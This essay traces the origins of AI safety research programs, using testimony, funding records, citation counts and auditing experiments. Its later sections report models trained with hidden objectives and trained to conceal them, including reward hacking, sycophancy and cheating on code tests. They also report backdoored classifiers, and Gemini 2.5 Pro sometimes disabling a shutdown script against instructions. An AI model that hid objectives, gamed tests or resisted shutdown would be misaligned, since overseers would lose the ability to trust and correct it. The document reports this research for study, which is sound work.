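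Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) supports much of this account. It contains notes on two conversations with Karnofsky in March and April 2015, shortly before Google published *Inceptionism*. By then Olah had worked on machine learning for two to two and a half years, and one of his projects was visualizing networks to understand what they did internally. The notes give no safety reason for that project. They list transparency, memory use, fairness and calibration as goals that got much less work than accuracy. But they also include two points for philanthropists: transparent AI deserves more attention, and industry might neglect work on the risks of AI. These points may have come from Amodei and Steinhardt, who were already scientific advisors to Open Philanthropy, since the notes rarely record who made which point.

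A year later Olah was Amodei's main co-author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah was therefore interested in safety by June 2016, which was after *Inceptionism* but before the main papers on feature visualization and circuits.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a detailed account of that interest in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He listed four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help, starting with the most important:

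1. **Auditing.** Developers could inspect a model before releasing it, and start again if they found a problem. Olah's team practiced with a game. One researcher tampered with a network, for example so that it labeled any picture of a cat and a dog together as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed without looking at the network's mistakes.
2. **Deliberate design.** Researchers who knew why their models worked could rely less on trial and error.
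3. **Feedback on process.** People could correct how a model reaches its decisions, as *Building Blocks* had proposed.
4. **Microscope AI.** People could train a model to make predictions and then study what it had learned, instead of letting it act in the world.

Hubinger warned that all of this was his own interpretation. Olah replied that it was pretty accurate but objected to getting the credit. He wrote that credit for whatever seemed new to alignment researchers belonged to a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around the journal Distill. Microscope AI, for example, owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term. Olah added that some people in this community disagreed with him about safety.

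So even a proposal for safer AI written up for readers worried about AI risk came partly from people outside their circle. Hubinger also reported that one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah believed very strong interpretability was possible. A community that largely doubted the program's central premise is unlikely to have supplied its methods.

Wiblin opened the other interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, by crediting Olah with about eight years of work on the alignment problem. Olah answered that he had no confident view of what the safety problem was, and that theorizing about it in advance "can really easily lead you astray". He wanted to examine real systems instead. Some of his worries were still close to those of the classical writers, such as that a model might do the right thing only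 to get reward, or that its behavior might change abruptly as it became more capable. Tests catch only the failures somebody has thought to test for, and Olah hoped that looking inside a model would reveal others.

Olah also said that researchers can find work that others undervalue either by caring about something others don't, such as safety, or by having an insight others lack. He thought that much of his own work depended on an insight, the belief that people can understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. On this account, the program's distinctive bet came from that belief, and a researcher with no interest in safety could have made the same bet.

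These statements conflict only if the program must have a single origin. Olah traced his ideas to the Distill community and his original question to curiosity, and he gave safety as a further reason for pursuing it. His remarks about Distill and about theorizing are especially credible because they were not what his audience most wanted to hear. His safety reasons need slightly more caution because the first interview also promoted Anthropic, which he had just helped to start. But *Concrete Problems* shows that he held such concerns five years earlier. The stated purposes of his papers therefore probably changed more because his audience changed than because his views did, at least after 2016. For the years before that, the evidence that he was motivated by curiosity is better than the evidence that he was motivated by safety, though much of it rests on his memory.

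### Amodei's two sources

In the 2016 interview with Conn, Amodei began explaining his interest in safety by describing failures he had seen at work. A speech recognizer could do almost as well as a person on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers but perform terribly on accented or noisy speech. Google's photo software had labeled people of color as gorillas. He found a fair amount of machine-learning research on such problems, but it was scattered across largely unrelated applications.

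He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but he believed researchers should, for now, stick to systems like those people were already building. He placed *Concrete Problems* between the scattered technical literature and this more distant speculation. Conn was interviewing him for the Future of Life Institute, whose listeners would have been glad to hear that Bostrom had inspired the paper, so he had little reason to play down the influence. By his account, the classical writers contributed something to the paper's purpose, but most of its material came from machine learning.

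A year later Amodei took the argument further in a conversation that jefftk (2017) summarized in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. He thought the most valuable safety research was also useful for present-day problems, and that people could do it like any other machine-learning research. If he was right, ordinary researchers had their own reasons to do much of that work, and safety researchers can claim less credit for its existence.

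In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives a short history of mechanistic interpretability. He calls Olah one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic program, and dates the early period from 2014 to 2020. When he and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the company and turned it toward language models. Amodei describes sparse autoencoders as an existing technique from signal processing, which Anthropic and others found useful at about the same time. As the head of Anthropic, he has little to gain by crediting outsiders, so this is good evidence that the method originated elsewhere.

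Amodei's history has gaps, and he warned that his experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had colored his view. The history starts five years after Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization, and it omits the language researchers whose earlier work Saphra and Wiegreffe described. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage over competitors.

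Amodei's case for the research still relies heavily on classical concerns, particularly that training might produce models that deceive people and seek power. He calls the existing theoretical arguments for this vague, and sympathizes both with readers who find them compelling and with those who find them laughable. He sees interpretability partly as a way to replace such arguments with evidence. A problem raised by classical AI-risk writers thus gave him a reason to develop methods they had not proposed.

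### Testimony on robustness

On a personal web page, Biggio recalls attacking spam filters, malware detectors, web security systems and biometric recognition systems that used machine learning "well before adversarial examples were even discovered". The account does not mention AI risk. The quoted wording credits deep-learning researchers with the discovery. In slides from October 2025, however, Biggio (2025) described Szegedy, Goodfellow and colleagues as having "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples while trying to interpret neural networks, which implies that the discovery came earlier.

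Biggio also writes on his page that the team was the first to formalize attacks on machine learning as optimization problems. Dalvi and colleagues had described the spammer's problem that way in 2004, and Biggio lists their paper among the pioneering work in his own slides. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to gradient-based attacks. Researchers describing their own careers have an incentive to define a discovery in terms of their own contribution, even when they are honest about the facts.

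Conference records are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory. Biggio and Roli list a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, held at a major machine-learning conference, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that followed it. They also list a 2013 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, and a workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Security researchers had therefore organized a field around attacks on machine learning seven years before *Superintelligence* came out.

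Biggio can speak for the security researchers, but not for the people who studied image networks. Szegedy, Goodfellow and Mądry gave scientific and practical reasons in their papers, but those reasons do not rule out private worries about advanced AI. A public connection between robustness and safety existed by November 2017, when Amodei, who was leading safety research at OpenAI, appeared in TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). The main attacks and defenses were already in print by then.

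### What safety researchers say about their own field

Other testimony comes from people who joined AI safety without founding any of the three programs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The participants included Hubinger, Neel Nanda, the forecaster and grantmaking researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI. McLean asked what they expected from advanced AI, what might prevent a catastrophe, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

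Nine of the 17 thought the community had relied too much on the theoretical arguments in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gleave did not find the long, abstract style of investigation particularly compelling. Alex Turner complained that people had not looked for ways to test these theories. He also objected to Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, would lead an advanced AI to seize control of its own reward. Turner thought some systems might do this, but that the method did not make it inevitable.

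Four participants made a similar complaint about research, and two of them criticized MIRI for relying on idealized models of agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that the theory-only projects of the past "did not work that well" and expected the current ones to do no better. Hubinger defended MIRI, saying that when it did most of its theoretical work, nobody had highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best option. He agreed that experiments had since become the better choice.

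Hubinger's defense is reasonable for questions about planning or deception, which a 2015 image classifier could hardly have helped answer. It is weaker for methods, because researchers were already attacking image classifiers and examining their internals at the time, and safety researchers later used versions of those techniques on language models. MIRI could not have known which techniques would carry over, but useful experiments were possible.

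The interviews are poor evidence about how many safety researchers hold these views. McLean chose participants partly for diversity and seniority, and partly for how easy they were to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, which McLean called "especially problematic" because so many participants criticized the institute. Nine of the 17 participants (53%) made the complaint about theory. If four MIRI researchers had also taken part and none had shared it, the proportion would have fallen to 43%. The 53% may also be too low, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, and some of the other eight participants may have agreed with the complaint.

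The complaint that people rely too much on theoretical arguments is also indirect evidence that classical AI-risk writing had a great deal of influence, since it implies that people use those arguments. Four participants said that people in the field deferred too readily to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. The critics mostly disputed the quality of the classical arguments and assumed that those arguments had shaped the community's beliefs.

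This influence apparently extended to what evaluation researchers chose to test. Jamie Bernardi told McLean that stories of AI takeover had led to a kind of testing that safety standards would otherwise have lacked, which agrees with Beth Barnes's reasons for testing whether models could copy themselves. However, Bernardi's remark is an opinion about what would have happened without those stories, and Bernardi belongs to the community that would deserve the credit.

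### Who paid, and when

Funding records can correct some of the weaknesses of testimony because they have dates. Money that arrives after a result cannot have produced it, though it can pay for later work. The table separates each program's early work from later work that had different sponsors.

| Work | Main early results | Who supported it | Did money connected with AI risk come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
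| Adversarial robustness | 2004–2014 | Mainly ordinary research sponsors and employers | No |
| Feature visualization | 2009–2018 | Universities, then Google | No |
| Circuits in image networks | 2020 | OpenAI | Partly |
| Circuits in language models | 2021–2022 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Benchmarks | 1980s | DARPA and IBM | No |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2022–2023 | The Alignment Research Center | Yes |

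Robustness is the clearest case of funding that came after the founding results. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy (2015) asked Steinhardt whether any neglected research in computer security might become important once AI was much more capable. This was an inquiry, not a grant. By then, the attacks on spam filters, PDF detectors and image networks had all appeared, as had the fast method of adversarial training. Some money from donors concerned about AI risk may have reached the area around this time, because notes from Karnofsky's 2015 conversations mention Future of Life Institute grantees working on "transparent/robust AI". Those grants could have helped later research, but they came too late to contribute to the founding results.

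Interpretability research depended more on salaries than on grants. The Thiel Fellowship supported Olah while he moved from working on 3D printers to studying neural networks, and Google then employed him while he worked on DeepDream and feature visualization. He later wanted to build a group with what he called a very idiosyncratic vision of interpretability. His manager and Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, were supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. Olah moved to OpenAI, where his team produced the Circuits work.

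According to McLean, safety was a stated primary concern when OpenAI was founded, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. 80,000 Hours described Anthropic in 2021 as a $100 million research company. That sum covered the whole company, and it came after feature visualization and the first circuits but before the main results on language models. Olah's reason for leaving Google is the best evidence that an employer concerned about safety made a difference. Without one, his program might have grown more slowly, but other laboratories might also have hired him, and language researchers were studying the insides of models without Anthropic's money.

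Funding for evaluation research divides along the same lines as its methods and purposes. DARPA and IBM paid for the early benchmarks decades before donors took an interest in AI risk. For dangerous-capability evaluations, that interest came first, since Barnes's team worked within an alignment nonprofit before it had published any results. The US government was unlikely to fund such groups because, according to Transformer, federal agencies had little interest in alignment research. Most organizations in the field turned instead to donors worried about advanced AI, often ones with close ties to effective altruism.

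The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also mainly funds. The total includes money for nonprofits, universities and individual researchers, and does not show how much went to each program. Funding since 2024 cannot explain how any of the three programs began, since even the first papers on sparse autoencoders and the tests of self-copying models date from 2023.

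Such money can still change which research program grows fastest. Donors connected with effective altruism support much of the training for new alignment researchers, including MATS, a program whose applications increased about twentyfold in three years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. But six of McLean's 17 participants named mechanistic interpretability as a promising direction, more than named any other, and two opposed it. The dates of the grants don't show whether funders created some of that enthusiasm or shared it for the same reasons as the researchers.

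## Evidence from counts of papers and citations

Interviews and grant records mostly concern a few prominent people and organizations. Counts can include thousands of papers by researchers nobody interviewed, but someone first has to decide which papers are about AI safety. Researchers who decided this differently have given opposite accounts of where the field came from.

### A review of 383 papers

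Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to test the common belief that AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. On November 1, 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also had to contain a word related to a stage of a system's life, but these included common words such as "model" and "data", so this requirement probably excluded few papers.

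The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted by the type of risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the types were:

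1. noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data or corrupted images
2. lack of monitoring, which includes interpretability
3. system misspecification, or misunderstanding what a system is supposed to do
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behavior, such as agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction

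The papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Wireheading, one of MIRI's old subjects, also appears under lack of control enforcement, but most of the list consists of ordinary engineering failures. The categories describe hazards, not researchers' reasons for caring about them, so they don't give an exact share of papers that address concrete problems without mentioning extinction.

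The search terms also favored this result. The three safety words included "robust" but not "interpretable", "existential" or "catastrophic". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum discussions. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its findings in blogs and forums until mid-2023, only months before the search, so the review must have missed much of that work. The reviewers were also advocating a position. Kasirzadeh argued in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's systems.

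### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted collaborations instead of topics, to find out how far safety researchers are separated from ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias, privacy and accountability. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 11,831 contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then judged whether each paper was mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442. Keywords alone were unreliable, wrongly marking 41% of unrelated papers in a test as safety and 56% as ethics.

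By their keywords, 2,874 of the remaining papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Their main measure of separation was homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

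The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the groups is counted once in the overall figure but again in each group's own figure. The three percentages imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors, and 17 join one of each. The figure for safety is then 47/(47 + 17), or about 73%. If the same authors had paired up at random, only about half of the links would have been within a group.

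Some of this separation comes from the labeling method. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both coauthors toward the safety label. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions with shuffled labels or links, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity between coauthors, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% that similarity explains.

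The gap looks smaller on their other measures. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps in the network, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected this closely. At seven steps, the difference between same-group and cross-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore reflects the network's dependence on its best-connected members, whatever they study.

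Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship is good evidence of who works together, but people can use each other's methods without having met. The study also compares safety with ethics, but most of the methods in adversarial robustness and interpretability came from other parts of machine learning.

### Two origin stories

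According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety began with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems* turned their worries into a technical agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead describe AI safety as a natural extension of older safety engineering, such as the work that made aircraft reliable.

Neither history comes from the counts. Roytburg and Miller give theirs as background, and the papers they counted start in 2020, too late to show how the field began. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base theirs on resemblance. For example, they compare research on noisy data with reliability engineering, but do not trace whether the machine-learning researchers took anything from the engineers.

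Each history of the field looks natural given the papers chosen for it. A search for "robust" in general scientific databases returns many ordinary engineering papers. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys that consider the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and their list includes "corrigibility", "shutdown problem", "power-seeking" and "existential risk". They also told the language model that protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats does not count as AI safety. A present-day version of Dalvi and colleagues' paper on spam might fail that test, and the count would then omit part of the field's ancestry in computer security.

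### One word, two answers

A count of papers can depend heavily on the search term. In a hypothetical set of 100 machine-learning papers, a reader sorts every paper by topic, and a computer searches the same papers for the word "alignment".

| Topic | Papers | Papers containing "alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 20 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 10 | 3 |
| Getting AI to pursue the intended goals | 10 | 9 |
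| Unrelated to safety | 45 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

The reader finds 55 safety papers, of which 36% are about robustness and 18% are about intended goals, the topic closest to classical AI-risk writing. The computer finds 25 papers, of which 8% are about robustness and 36% are about intended goals. Eight of the 25 are irrelevant, perhaps about lining up medical images or matching words between languages. Removing them makes the result more lopsided, because intended goals then account for 9 of the remaining 17 papers, or 53%, and it doesn't recover the papers the search missed.

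Paper counts depend heavily on the search terms used. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which tracks preprints by topic, dropped the bare word "interpretability" from its search because it matched almost all of general machine learning. With narrower terms, it counted 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. Adding up such counts across topics would also exaggerate the size of the field, since a paper that matches several topics is counted several times.

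Definitions can matter as much as search terms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reclassified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety. It counted only research on highly capable systems as safety and put general robustness and explanation in a separate class called reliability. By this standard, 27.3% of the papers were about safety, 31.0% reliability, 32.1% general machine learning, and 9.6% ethics. The two studies mostly agreed about ethics papers, so they disagreed largely about the boundaries of safety.

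### Counts by topic

Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found no safety paper whose abstract named these communities. Their study also gives a detailed count of safety papers by topic. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

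| Topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 |
| Safeguards | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Other topics | 84 |

Interpretability, red-teaming, adversarial robustness and the two kinds of evaluation make up 1,412 of the 2,182 papers, or 65%. This figure understates robustness research, because Silva and Oduro put attacks on image classifiers, the work that made robustness research famous, under reliability. The safety papers' methods also resembled those of mainstream machine learning. Almost 94% of the papers relied on automated metrics, which benchmark contests had made standard.

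The research that descends most clearly from classical AI-risk writing is scarce in this count. Agent foundations, MIRI's kind of theory, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight), mainly because the rest of the field grew. Dangerous-capability evaluations are also scarce, partly because Silva and Oduro did not include industry reports such as OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, through which ARC's early tests of the model became known.

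Classification adds some uncertainty. Silva and Oduro checked the first model's labels against a second model's, and the two sets of labels matched 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. Errors of that size could easily change the total number of safety papers, but they are unlikely to reverse the order of topics as far apart as interpretability and agent foundations.

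A count of safety papers can also omit a topic because it has become mainstream. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces research on training language models with human feedback and related methods back to *Concrete Problems*. The number of these papers grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the technique became a standard way to train commercial models. An analyst who now classifies them as general machine learning will miss safety research's influence on the mainstream field.

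### Papers and citations by institution

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. A historian who measured the research by citations would therefore give companies a larger role than one who counted papers.

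Citation totals are also sensitive to single papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research was 17,709, so including the paper would have raised it by almost three quarters.

Roytburg and Miller trace part of the field to worries about existential risk, and Strauss and colleagues do the same for alignment and evaluation research. This too is a historical claim that their counts do not test. It fits tests for dangerous capabilities fairly well, but not benchmarks, which DARPA was sponsoring in the 1980s.

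### What citations miss

None of these studies counted how often safety papers cite classical AI-risk writing. Such a count would be better evidence about methods than about problems and motives. For example, ARC's 2023 report on autonomous tasks would show no classical influence, although ARC was testing a fear that Bostrom had described.

Following citations back through intermediate papers would recover some of these links, such as the one from Shevlane and colleagues back to Armstrong. But after a few steps almost any machine learning paper connects to almost any other, so someone would still have to read the papers to find out which links passed on an idea.

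Other ideas spread without being cited. A count of references would miss the conversations about safety that Olah and his coauthors acknowledged, for example, and it also misses forum posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to reduce this second gap by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, since new safety work often appears first in preprints and blog posts. Their enlarged collection contained 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers.

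That collection also shows that counting references can overstate influence. About 40% of the safety papers referred to AI ethics, but only about 5% discussed it seriously or combined its concerns with those of AI safety. The other papers that referred to it did so only in passing. A reference to Bostrom in the first paragraph of a robustness paper could be just as superficial.

The counts in these studies are more likely to understate the influence of classical AI-risk writing than that of mainstream research, especially on which problems researchers choose and why they work on them. Mainstream researchers publish mostly at conferences, which the studies cover well, while people influenced by classical AI-risk writing did much of their early work on forums and in private conversation.

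## Evidence from controlled tests

A method can attract thousands of papers without being very useful. To test whether the methods that safety researchers inherited help with safety, researchers need problems with known answers. Ordinary models provide few of these because nobody has a complete list of their flaws, so researchers have planted flaws in models and asked other people to find them.

### The auditing game

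By 2019, Olah's team at OpenAI was testing whether auditors could find flaws deliberately put into a model, such as an image classifier altered to see a rifle whenever a cat and a dog appeared together. According to Hubinger's account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably. A researcher who explores a network freely will usually find something interesting, but an auditor has to find the specific flaw. Hubinger wrote that the tools might catch ordinary mistakes as long as the model was not trying to deceive them.

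Image classifiers are still a convenient way to explain the game. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a two-team version and illustrates it with a cat-and-dog classifier that gives the wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in the picture.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied the game to a language model. They trained the model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and then to conceal it. Human teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with a range of auditing tools. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective.

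Four teams are too few to show which tools affected the results, and a team can't repeat the game because it already knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, replaced the human teams with AI agents that could start afresh each time. An agent could chat with the target model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one example, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

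A single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. This is good evidence that interpretability helped with a real safety problem, though it comes from one model, and the researchers had used the same game to develop their agents. Searching the training data is also ordinary information retrieval, and it requires access to the data.

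Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made copies of one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviors. These included deferring to users even when they were wrong, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described a fictional model behaving like that. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

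An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them examined the target model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. Without the second model, the same prompting techniques were no better than chat.

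Tools that looked inside the target model had mixed results. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

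The exception was a group of models that were skeptical of regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features concerning AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Two of the tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 runs each.

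The agent caused some of the failures. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue by identifying features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behavior. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have made better use of the clue. The experiment therefore measures how much sparse autoencoders help a particular kind of user, and Sheshadri and colleagues expected the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve.

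Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on a narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops over all of training may be spread more widely. This limitation applies to every auditing game described here, and it probably makes interpretability tools look more effective than they are.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

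Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether that work was producing useful results. The usual measures could not settle this, because researchers can calculate how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity and how few features it needs, but have no list of the model's true features to compare with the result. The team therefore chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, which can be defined without reference to interpretability.

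They compared two kinds of probe. A linear probe works on the raw activations x₁, …, xₙ and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the request as harmful. A sparse probe applies the same formula to the autoencoder's feature strengths, but at most k of its weights can be nonzero. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

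The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on about 3,850 others from different sources and with different disguises. Some of the requests looked harmful but were not. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single feature could not fit its training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

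The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. These did significantly worse too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The loss function described earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose that features point in directions at right angles and that one of them has a true strength of s. Training chooses the strength f that minimizes

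(s − f)² + λf,

and the answer is f = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1.2, a topic with a strength of 5 comes out as 4.4, but a trace of harmful intent with a strength of 0.5 comes out as 0. The reconstruction is still close to the original, yet no probe can recover the intent from it. This is only one possible explanation. Smith and colleagues also considered that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe was combining many smaller concepts and the autoencoder was working as designed.

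Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team then cleaned up the data, which slightly favored the linear probes because they might otherwise have learned the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods achieved similar results when used to look for accidental patterns and poor data. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that sparse-autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions, where one might have expected them to be most useful.

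A later test from Anthropic used natural behavior instead of planted flaws. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI system searched a model's answers for anything unexpected, such as an odd coding mistake. For each case, the system edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured whether the behavior changed. For example, if misleading parameter names had caused the mistake, renaming the parameters should prevent it. A second AI then predicted the outcome of each experiment, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder.

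None of the three tools improved the predictions, although the researchers had picked them because they had helped in earlier auditing games. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the tools usually described the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which the predictor already had, but almost never a causal connection between them.

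Karvonen and colleagues thought researchers should treat causal claims based on the tools' readings as suggestive only. They had little incentive to exaggerate the problem, since their own company regularly makes such claims in its safety reports. They did not conclude that the tools were useless. Most of the behaviors were simple, and anyone who can run the model can check such cases directly. Anthropic uses the tools mainly where nobody can run that check, for instance to learn whether a model believed it was doing something wrong.

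### The pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, their team later gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a version it can measure in today's models, and tries the simplest method first, whether or not that involves examining the model's internals.

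The team had been disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. For much of 2024, the team had improved the trade-off between an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the number of features the autoencoder used, without knowing how small the error needed to be. The remaining error showed no sign of disappearing. Models also tend to compensate when one of their parts is disabled, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret, and long chains of reasoning and tool use had made the computations more complicated. Meanwhile, models had started to deceive people or recognize tests often enough for researchers to study this behavior directly.

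One of the team's examples concerns shutdown, the subject of MIRI's *Corrigibility*. While solving a series of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro received notice that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritize the problems or the shutdown, though a reader of Omohundro or Bostrom might have suspected a drive for self-preservation. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This was a single model in one artificial setting, so the result doesn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis, but it shows how a simple experiment can distinguish self-preservation from confusion about instructions.

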